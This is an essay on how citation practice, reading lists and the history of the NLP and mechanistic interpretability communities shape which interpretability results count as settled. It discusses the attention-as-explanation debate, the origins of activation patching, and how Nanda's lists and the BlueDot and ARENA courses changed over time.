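# How reading lists and citations shape which interpretability results count as settled

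## What does it take for an interpretability result to count as settled?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that the network's behaviour depends on, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a network's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. The term also refers to a research community that formed after 2020, alongside an older community of language researchers with similar questions.

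A few technical terms recur in this report. A transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates a list of numbers for each token at every layer. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a small set of network components that researchers say carries out a particular task. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to test whether that part of the network affects the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations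 as a combination of a few features from a large set.

Much of this research appears in blog posts, company reports and preprints. Barez and colleagues colour the citations in their overview diagram orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review. So a newcomer can't tell which results to rely on from a journal's name alone, and first has to decide what "settled" would mean.

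### Six senses of "settled"

People use "settled" to mean at least six things: that a result is often cited, widely taught, used without testing, replicated, shown to generalise, or true. These are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

Citation counts measure attention. Authors cite a paper when they rely on its finding, when they dispute it, or when they want a standard reference for the introduction. Papers with many early citations can also gain more because they are easier to find. Lecturers choose results for other reasons, and may pick one because it fits into an afternoon's exercise on a small model, or teach a well-known mistake as a cautionary example.

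Researchers can use a result without testing it, and this is hard to see because shared code can carry an assumption into hundreds of projects whose authors have never read or cited the paper behind it.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs, and a student can do that for a paper nobody cites. Replication is weaker evidence if the student reruns the original code, because any bugs in it would affect the new result too. Generalisation means that the result also holds for models, data or tasks beyond those first studied. A circuit might appear in every rerun on one small model but be absent from another model. Conversely, several teams might find an effect in new models even though nobody has repeated the original experiment.

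An interpretability claim is true if, as worded, it correctly describes the network it is about. It can be true even if no other network works that way and no one has read it. A pattern can also appear in every network while the explanation for it is wrong. For example, probes might detect a property in the activations of every model tested, even though none of those models uses that property to produce its output.

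### How a claim hardens into a fact

The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck described how claims become facts in a 1935 book built around the history of the Wassermann test for syphilis. He sorted scientific writing by its readers. Researchers write journal papers for others working on the same problem, and these papers are personal and provisional. Handbooks organize a selection of them into a system, which textbooks present to students and popular works present to everyone else. Writers drop the hedges along the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ludwik Fleck*, popular writing replaces phrases like "it seems that" with "it is a fact that", and in Fleck's words the textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact".

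Fleck did not regard this as cheating. On this view the judgment that a phenomenon exists belongs to a large body of specialists, and someone has to consolidate it so that others can build on it. The trouble is the order in which people learn. Future scientists read popular works first, then textbooks, and only later the journal papers, so they meet the certainty before the doubts. (Fleck also held that facts are social constructs, a much stronger thesis. The observation about genres doesn't need it.)

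Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, acknowledged that Fleck's book had anticipated many of his own ideas, and later suggested that Fleck's remarks on handbook science might have been the starting point for his own on textbooks. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn complains that textbooks distort history by presenting science as a finished product. After a change of theory, their authors rewrite them, keeping mainly the parts of the past that seem to lead up to the present view. Students accept the theory on the authority of teacher and book. A student trained this way would have difficulty telling whether evidence had settled a question or people had stopped asking it.

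Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979) grew out of Latour's stay in a hormone laboratory. Its chapter *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory* sorts scientists' statements into five types. Type 1 is speculation. Type 2 is a claim accompanied by remarks about how good the evidence is. Type 3 is an assertion with a lighter qualification, often just a reference and a date. Type 4 is the bare assertion, common in textbooks, that A has a certain relationship with B. Type 5 is a claim so taken for granted that scientists state it only when a newcomer asks. Latour and Woolgar call the qualifications "modalities". A claim loses one, for example, when "was reported to be X" becomes "is X". In their account, scientists work to get colleagues to drop the modalities from a claim and borrow it as established.

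Statements can also lose standing. In one exchange in the laboratory, a colleague turned a measurement everyone had taken for granted back into a conjecture by pointing out that another hormone might be producing the effect. Latour and Woolgar also concede that grammar alone doesn't determine a statement's standing. A reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that particular people made the claim, or strengthen it by supplying support that a bare assertion lacks.

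The three accounts give reason to expect that a claim can be more or less widely accepted than its evidence warrants. They don't imply that hardened claims are false, since true claims lose their qualifications in the same way.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Interpretability has a well-documented case. Before transformers became dominant, many language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, with an added attention mechanism. This mechanism gives each word position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average. A text with each word coloured by its weight looks very much like an explanation. In 2016 Li and colleagues wrote that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", which is close to a type 4 statement. But in *Attention is not Explanation*,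 Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote that they knew of no formal evaluation of the assumption behind this claim. They noted that one of them had presented attention that way himself.

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention shows which words are responsible for a model's output. They reasoned that if it does, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared it with two such measures, how sharply the output responds to small changes in a word (the gradient) and how much the output changes when the word is left out. The tasks were text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, and the model was mainly a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions. Agreement was modest. On a rank correlation where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement, attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only 0.08 and 0.13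 on the two classes of a newsgroup task. A much simpler model that processes each word separately scored about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, since its internal state at each position mixes in information from the surrounding words.

Then they altered the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. An adversarial search looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value, and it frequently found weights that were almost maximally different. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the substitute on "was", but the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as when a model had to recognise diabetes from hospital notes. A few telltale words decided the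 positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

The conclusions section of "Attention is not Explanation" limits the findings to recurrent models and a handful of attention variants, does not treat the rival importance measures as ground truth, and allows that several explanations may be acceptable at once. These qualifications are missing from the title and from the abstract's closing line, which says that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations, so the claim had lost some of its qualifications before anyone else cited the paper.

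Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within six months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Using Jain and Wallace's released code, they reproduced the classifiers' scores to within about 0.02 on six datasets. They skipped a seventh because some of its source tweets had disappeared. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered attention weights. They argued that a model's attention parameters are learned together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights separately for each text does not show that any actual model would attend that way. They added that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

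They proposed four tests of their own:

- They froze attention to equal weights everywhere. On two news datasets the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly fell (0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets could not decide the matter: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For the negative diabetes cases it varied a great deal, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.
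- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.905 with the recurrent model's. The original weights evidently carry some information about which words matter.
- They trained whole adversarial models, rewarding each for matching the original predictions and for moving its attention away from the original's.

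The fourth test gave mixed results. Adversarial models did exist, and one matched the original's score on film reviews with clearly different attention. This confirmed part of the claim Wiegreffe and Pinter were disputing. But the adversarial models' attention could not differ from the original's as much as the text-by-text substitutes had, and in three of the four datasets their weights were poor guides for the simple network (0.700 on film reviews). Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion depends on the difference between a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, and a faithful one, which reflects what the model actually used. They held that the findings count against attention as the only faithful explanation, but not against its use for plausible ones.

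The claim that very different attention can accompany the same prediction has been through a replication by its critics, which most results have not. How far it generalises is less clear. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) gathered the papers that built on the dispute and found that most rested on one or two tasks chosen by their authors, with different architectures, and often without citing each other. In one of these papers, Vashishth and colleagues suggest that the answers conflict because the tasks differ. When the input is a single text, attention acts as little more than a gate and changing it has little effect, but in translation or in comparing two sentences, changing it badly damages performance. Neely and colleagues challenged even the point on which both 2019 papers agreed. They found that explanation methods in general agree only slightly with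 one another, and concluded that attention's disagreement with other methods does not count against it.

Some later citations leave out details of this record. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Jain and Wallace for the remark that studying models' attention patterns "can often be misleading". *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) states that attention visualisation gives unreliable explanations "in many contexts". Both statements are hedged and may well be right, since Sharkey and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models, including transformers, to rely on gendered words while keeping those words out of the attention map. But both omit the restriction to recurrent networks and the better result for the simple model. Other authors keep the scope. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring,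 and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), for example, notes that the early studies mostly covered encoder models doing classification, then tests language models that generate text.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Someone entering the field now could therefore miss the earlier argument over whether attention patterns show which inputs matter. Researchers in that community still present attention patterns as evidence of which inputs matter, though Saphra and Wiegreffe add that these researchers more often back the claim with causal tests.

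*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the question unlikely to be resolved soon, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation* still called it contested in July 2026. Many researchers have avoided the question by using other methods. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use attention, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two standard replacements for raw attention weights in transformers, one that combines attention across all the layers and one that traces the output score back through the whole network. The narrow claim that a heatmap from a recurrent classifier does not by itself identify the words responsible for a prediction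 looks safe. The 2019 title makes a much broader claim, and whether it is true still depends on the model, the task and what one counts as an explanation.

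## Where did the standard reading list come from, and what did it leave out?

The researchers who argued over attention worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Few of them would have called their work mechanistic interpretability in 2019, because the term wasn't yet in public use. A few years later, a second group was studying the same kind of model, and its members wrote most of the guides that newcomers now read.

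### Two routes to the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this history in "Mechanistic?". Both come from the NLP side of it, though they thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures on the other side, for discussing it with them. They date focused NLP work on the insides of neural networks to about 2016. In much of the earliest work, researchers inspected single neurons by eye and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. They then used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence.

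Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience at first. That changed in 2018 with BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop that immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

By then, probing researchers had also made some mistakes and learned how to avoid them. Several early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a high probe score on its own was weak evidence of what a model had learned. Researchers responded with control experiments, limits on probe complexity, and interventions to check whether the model used the property being probed for. Anyone who came to probing without reading this work would have to rediscover these problems and their fixes.

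The mechanistic interpretability community started by studying vision models. Around 2020, "machine learning" mostly meant computer vision. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, and many people had stopped trusting them. Olah has recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain who was so put off by saliency maps that he dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to get such people to reconsider the field. The term first appeared in public in March 2020, in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill until April 2021. The researchers tried to explain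 what neurons in vision models do by examining the weights that connect them.

Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and switched to language models. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread, a series of articles on the company's own website, began in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A report on induction heads followed in March 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it before will follow it again. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new in vision, but in language they see it as a continuation of what NLP researchers were already doing. They make an exception for the work on induction heads, because earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behavior, while this report explained how a pair of heads works together.

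### Forums, Discord servers and invitation-only workshops

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted even a preprint. Many had come from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought language models might pose an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. The MATS training programme has been a common way for them to enter the field since 2021.

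Some members of this community opposed publication, arguing that interpretability findings would help companies build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics but found that it took a lot of work. Nanda wrote in 2023 that rewriting one study to suit academic interests and language had been "a bunch of effort".

Researchers can publish a forum post as soon as an experiment is finished, and anyone can comment on it. But in this case, the two groups saw little of each other's work. NLP researchers who followed their own conferences would not have come across the posts, and no NLP reviewer was there to point out references missing from a LessWrong post. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest, when many NLP researchers didn't know this work was on the forums. ACL's preprint policy also discouraged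 mechanistic researchers from submitting papers until ACL changed it.

There was also no textbook. *A Mathematical Framework* is a hard place to start, so newcomers needed someone to tell them what to read and in what order. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which its authors present as the first comprehensive review of the field, describes the most accessible introductions until then as scattered across blogs and lists. Of the seven it cites, Olah wrote or led three, Nanda wrote three, and Sharkey led one. So for several years, a beginner's picture of the field depended heavily on what Olah and Nanda found important.

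Saphra and Wiegreffe observe in a footnote that popular guides often begin the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022. They give three examples: a podcast episode with Nanda, a list on GitHub, and Nanda's 2024 reading list. Three examples are weak evidence for "often", and the cutoff in Nanda's list isn't strict. *A Mathematical Framework* is the only paper under "Foundational Work", but the optional reading at the end includes a few older items, such as a 2020 forum post. Still, the list includes almost nothing from the NLP work of 2016 to 2020.

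### Who introduced activation patching?

Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of what the standard reading list leaves out concerns activation patching, one of the field's basic techniques. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are responsible for gender stereotypes. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect of the change as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus one, which comes to about 92.6.

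To trace this effect through the network, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set one neuron or attention head to the value it takes when the sentence is about a man. The resulting change in the ratio is that component's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word in the sentence and held the component at its original value. Much of the total effect ran through a small part of the network.

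The step that measures the indirect effect is what researchers now call activation patching. Atticus Geiger and two colleagues also used the technique in 2020, in a BlackboxNLP paper on how models handle entailment and negation. Vig and colleagues took the mathematics from research on causal inference, where it helps to separate, for example, a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin patients take for its side effects. They also cited a 2018 NLP paper in which researchers altered a recurrent network's internal states and observed what happened to its grammar.

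Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same framework to factual recall. Researchers usually call this the ROME paper, after the editing method it introduced. The tracing part uses three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" usually makes the model lose the answer.
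- In the third run the noise stays, but the researchers restore one internal state to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues for the framework, both in their introduction and where they describe the method. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers.

Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, left out the earlier work when it described activation patching as "A technique introduced in the ROME paper". Its definition uses two different inputs, which is closer to the earlier experiment with the nurse and the man than to the ROME experiments, which used noise. (Nanda defines the noise version separately, as causal tracing.) Readers had some reason to rely on the guide, since Nanda writes that it "strives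 to be a canonical source for explaining concepts in the field". Saphra and Wiegreffe corrected the attribution in a footnote two years later.

People probably credit the paper they learned a technique from. The ROME paper got a lot of attention, and Nanda later said its use of tracing "significantly influenced the field". The split between the two communities explains less than it seems to. The first version of Vig and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large general machine learning conference where the ROME paper also appeared, and the ROME paper cites their work on its first page.

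The glossary's error about who came first doesn't affect how well activation patching works or make anyone's circuit wrong, but a reader who starts with work from 2022 can miss the older paper's other findings. Vig and colleagues found, for instance, that some components amplify one another's effects while others act fairly independently, which is useful to know before testing components one at a time.

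Nanda's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), avoids the mistake. It credits the ROME paper only with having "used" the technique, and gives "causal mediation analysis" as one of the technique's other names. But the list includes neither of the 2020 papers, so readers get the older name without the paper that would explain it.

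### The complaint about reinvention

When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained in public posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, that they were presenting old ideas as new. Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel said that many of the claims in a post about autoencoders had appeared before, apart from the autoencoder itself, and that much of the previous work went unacknowledged. Michael Saxon complained about people who ignore the ACL literature, but also blamed policies that made it harder for junior researchers to publicise their papers.

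The paper's social media posts are weak evidence of how common the problem was, because two members of one camp chose them. Its technical comparisons are stronger evidence. NLP researchers had published on sparse, interpretable word representations by 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular in the mechanistic community. The logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next-word prediction from its middle layers, resembles earlier probes and has drawn one of the same criticisms, that it gives a largely incomplete account of cause and effect. Reusing a method without the controls that earlier researchers had found necessary can make a result look better supported than it is. This does more harm than just giving an old method a new name, which mostly reduces earlier researchers' citation counts.

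*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey that also recounts the clash, reports that mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations gave more insight into how models behave. This answer has some merit. Circuit research looks at how components combine to perform a task, an idea NLP researchers have since taken up, and mechanistic researchers also test attention patterns causally more often. But they did not invent causal testing, as the two papers from 2020 show, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic work rarely refers to causality explicitly.

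Another reply is that the newcomers brought people and money, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree. They credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity and mention charities that have given millions of dollars in grants. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked researchers who had not yet started a PhD what excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Far more people now have a reason to read the older papers, though they first need to be told about them.

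Nanda defends the 2024 list as a guide for people with limited time who want to get up to speed quickly, and writes that it is "deliberately not following academic norms like necessarily citing the first paper introducing something". Nanda also warns that it is "massively biased towards recent work" and includes a good deal of Nanda's own. This defence of the list seems right, because a beginner who wants to run an experiment this week needs a good tutorial more than an accurate history. The list also has a section on papers whose flaws later work exposed. The defence doesn't excuse the glossary, where Nanda did say who came first and got it wrong. A list that is reasonable as one person's recommendations can still leave gaps in what newcomers know if it is the only history most of them read.

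### How far have the communities merged?

By 2024, NLP researchers had begun to describe their own work as mechanistic and to speak at mechanistic workshops, including the first one at ICML that year. Few mechanistic researchers took part in NLP events in return. BlackboxNLP's organisers had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that the mechanistic community's new engagement with peer review hadn't extended to specialist NLP venues. In slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still reported that mechanistic researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach".

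Since then, researchers from the two communities have written papers together. The paper by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, as well as academics, including Geiger, lead author of one of the overlooked 2020 papers. The index ML Anthology shows that it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, and that Nanda had several papers that year at ICLR and ICML, two general machine learning conferences. He wrote one of them with Javier Ferrando, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe had counted among the NLP researchers inspired by circuits.

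The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers the NLP work that most earlier guides skipped. Its authors include Saphra as well as Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad, whose work on probes and neurons belongs to the older NLP tradition. The survey traces the field's history to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn interpretable features, and connects sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. Barez and colleagues write that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged" under the name mechanistic interpretability. But the survey runs to well over a hundred pages, and a newcomer can read Nanda's list much more quickly.

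*Unboxing the Black Box* reported in 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of NLP researchers embracing it. The community also still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Some researchers want to reserve the term for explanations that follow the whole causal path from a model's input to its output. That would exclude most of the early mechanistic work, including the original account of induction heads.

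## What do the main lists and courses teach, and how have they changed?

Nanda's 2024 list leaves out nearly all of the older NLP work, but newcomers can start elsewhere. Those who like to learn by writing code can use the free exercises from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp, while those who prefer reading and discussion can join a course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, BlueDot Impact reports training over 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses, which it calls "the main entry point into the AI safety field". Several surveys also address beginners directly.

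Most of these guides have changed a lot since 2022, though at different speeds. They also differ in how fully they cover the weaknesses of particular results.

### Ten papers that keep coming back

Nanda published the first version of the list in October 2022, as *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. It has four tiers, from "Priority 1" down to "Bonus". The 2024 version sorts papers mostly by topic, but keeps a "Bonus" section for work that Nanda doesn't consider essential. BlueDot Impact divides its readings into core and optional. Its interpretability unit, *Unit 6*, had five core readings both in 2023 and in a later version from 2024 or after. ARENA builds exercises around papers instead of assigning the papers as reading. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists the twelve interpretability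 exercise sets available in August 2026.

Ten works from 2020 to 2022 turn up repeatedly in these materials. Six of them need a word of introduction:

- *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread. It proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that these connect into circuits, and that similar ones form in different networks.
- *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition.
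- The indirect object identification (IOI) paper described a circuit in a small version of GPT-2. It completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary".
- Nanda's grokking analysis reverse-engineered a tiny network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Grokking is a sudden shift from memorising examples to solving the general problem.
- Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board internally.
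- *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that the texts that most activate a neuron can follow one pattern in one dataset and a quite different pattern in another.

| Work | Nanda 2022 | Nanda 2024 | BlueDot Impact 2023 | BlueDot Impact, 2024 or later | ARENA 2026, from Kaieda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (OpenAI, 2020) | Priority 1 | – | Core | Core | – |
| Logit lens (blog post, 2020) | Priority 3 | Bonus | – | – | – |
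| *A Mathematical Framework* (Anthropic, 2021) | Priority 1 | "Foundational Work" | Optional | – | Ideas in introductory set |
| *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Google, 2021) | Priority 3 | Bonus | – | Optional | – |
| Induction heads report (Anthropic, 2022) | Priority 2 | Bonus | – | Optional | Heads in introductory set |
| ROME (universities, 2022) | Priority 3 | "Paper Back-and-Forths" | Core | Optional | – |
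| *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) | Priority 1 | Main list | Core | Optional | Own set |
| IOI (Redwood Research, 2022) | Priority 3 | Main list | – | Optional | Own set |
| Grokking analysis (Nanda, 2022) | Priority 3 | Bonus | – | – | Own set |
| Othello model (universities, 2022) | In a later note | "Paper Back-and-Forths" | – | Optional | Own set |

The guides draw on a common pool of papers but differ on which ones a beginner needs. The table includes only recurring papers, so overlap is expected and the gaps are more informative. *Toy Models* is the only work in every column. Nanda's two lists share eight of the ten papers. BlueDot Impact included four in 2023 and seven in the later version, but only *Zoom In* remained core. Nanda had dropped *Zoom In* by 2024, yet *AI Interpretability*, the syllabus of a 2026 university course, describes it as the "Canonical introduction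 to mechanistic interpretability".

They agree more about whose work to read. Four of the ten works came from the researchers behind the Circuits and Transformer Circuits threads. The same circle produced all six entries in the top two tiers of Nanda's 2022 list. The bottom tier has an entry for everything else Chris Olah has written, where Nanda admits to being "somewhat biased on this".

The 2024 list draws on more groups. Of the 41 works that have their own entries, 15 are from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and another nine are from people Nanda supervised through MATS. Nanda's annotations identify 16 of the 41 as his own work or that of his team or students. He apologises for probably not having marked them all, and the unmarked works include *A Mathematical Framework* and the induction heads report, both of which he co-wrote. Readers who know this can allow for it, and people tend to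 give the best advice about work they know well, but someone who follows the list will still see the field largely through Nanda's collaborations.

An exchange under the 2022 list shows how a work can be left off a reading list. Nanda had put a survey of research on networks' inner structure in the bottom tier, as a guide to "the rest of interpretability". He described most academic interpretability as rarely useful in his own work, but recommended skimming the survey to check whether he was being arrogant. A reader pointed out that the survey seemed to fit Nanda's own idea of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda replied that this was a fair point and that he had "only vaguely skimmed that survey". The 2024 version of the list doesn't include it.

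### How Nanda's verdicts moved

Nanda moved the induction heads report from the second tier of his reading list in 2022 to "Bonus" in 2024. He based the demotion on the report's influence, saying that "nothing important in mech interp has properly built on this". He used the same words about his own grokking paper, which he considered one of the most rigorous pieces of work in the field. He still told readers that the idea of an induction head is very important to know, and that they could learn it from *A Mathematical Framework*. He had already expressed doubts about the report in the 2022 list. He thought its finding that the heads form at about the same time in all models was "somewhat overblown", because his preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends on training settings.

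Nanda's opinion of ROME, the paper on locating and editing facts, fell further. In 2022 it was a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper by anyone other than Olah. In 2024 he thought its method and tests worth engaging with deeply only "as a pedagogical exercise". His comments on the paper's individual parts changed less. In both years he praised the tracing experiments, and in 2022 he was already advising readers to skim or skip the editing. The main change was that in 2024 he explained to readers what was wrong with the editing, citing two follow-up papers.

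Nanda changed his mind most about sparse autoencoders. His original 2022 list didn't include them, but a note he added later put Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper that brought them to wide attention, in the top tier. By mid-2024 they had the longest section in the main list, with eight entries, and Nanda called them "one of the most promising tools in mech interp right now". But he warned that researchers still had a very limited understanding of them, and that if they were as useful as people thought, "they should be better than existing baselines in a fair fight" on some real task.

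In September 2025 Nanda published a much longer guide for people who want to do this research. It warns newcomers about fads. In Nanda's account, a line of work becomes very popular for a year or so, makes some progress and runs into many limitations, and then the field moves on. Someone catching up through the literature may not notice, and starts a project in an area that experienced researchers have left. He gives two past examples:

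- The first is interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his grokking work. He now considers these models too artificial for detailed findings about them to carry over to real ones.
- The second is finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, as in the IOI paper. Once researchers had a circuit, there was often no obvious next step, because each component tended to do several unrelated jobs.

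Nanda adds that the field is near the end of a third fad, for small improvements and simple applications of SAEs, and that some of his own papers belong to it. SAEs had not changed the field as he had hoped. But the same guide lists using an SAE among four techniques every beginner must learn, and he still encourages people to use SAEs as tools, particularly when they don't know in advance what they are looking for.

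A topic can be a fad in this sense even if its results are correct. Nanda gave up on toy algorithmic models partly because researchers basically know by now that such models are sometimes interpretable, so another demonstration adds little. Researchers leave a topic when its main result fails, but they also leave when it holds up and they run out of interesting questions. A newcomer who sees only that people have stopped publishing on grokking can't tell which happened.

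### Advice on what to skip

Both versions of the list tell readers which parts of a paper to read closely and which to skip. For the induction heads report, Nanda recommends close reading of the key concepts and two of the arguments, one of which covers the finding that the heads also help with translation. He suggests skimming or skipping "All the rigour - basically everything I didn't mention", because the paper "goes way overboard on rigour". This is sensible advice for readers with little time. But according to the abstract, the evidence is causal for small attention-only models and only correlational for larger ones, and the details supporting this distinction are in the part Nanda suggests skimming or skipping.

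For the IOI paper, Nanda recommends replicating the circuit and thinking hard about the techniques, but he is less sure that the paper is worth reading closely. He says its material on completeness, meaning whether a proposed circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, doesn't interest him much. A reader who skips that material will learn how the circuit is supposed to work but not how well the paper tested whether anything was missing.

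Something similar has happened to causal scrubbing, a demanding test of interpretability claims from Redwood Research. The researcher lists every change to a model's activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, makes all of them together, and measures how much the model's performance suffers. In 2024 Nanda called it his favourite attempt at measuring the quality of an explanation, but he also wrote that it was painful to implement and that researchers could probably get away with not doing the full version. BlueDot Impact made it optional, and ARENA seems to have left it out. *How ARENA course material gets made*, whose author wrote much of the course, explains the decision not to write exercises on "causal tracing", but the description refers to Redwood's work on a small model that classifies brackets, which fits causal scrubbing. The post says that the method was no longer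 a very active research area, and that it seemed unsatisfying for students "because it's high on rigour" and doesn't contain many unique ideas. Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself, but a beginner could go through all of these materials without ever running one of the field's strictest tests.

The annotations also contain many warnings that readers wouldn't find in the papers' abstracts. Nanda calls *A Mathematical Framework* an "absolute classic", but says it somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand even tiny transformers, and points readers to critiques. He notes that *Towards Monosemanticity* studied only a one-layer model. For the follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic used an SAE feature to make Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Nanda warns that this demonstration doesn't mean SAEs are the best way to steer a model. He also says that he and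 his co-authors on an Anthropic paper about a new activation function first thought they had solved superposition, but had only hidden it elsewhere in the network.

The 2024 list's section on flawed papers, "Paper Back-and-Forths", covers two cases. The first is ROME. Nanda describes the editing method, asks readers whether they can see the problem, and gives the answer in a letter-substitution cipher so that they can think about it first. The second is the Othello model, where Li and colleagues could read the board only with a non-linear probe. Nanda showed that a simpler linear probe works if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. This section teaches how interpretability results go wrong better than anything in the surveys or in BlueDot Impact's units.

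However, Nanda doesn't encourage people to read the refutations themselves. For both ROME follow-ups, he writes that the summary gives the key information and that he wouldn't prioritise a deep read. So readers take the correction, like many original claims, on the authority of someone who knows the field. The correction is probably right, but readers who accept it this way wouldn't know how strong the evidence against ROME is or which of its claims the evidence concerns.

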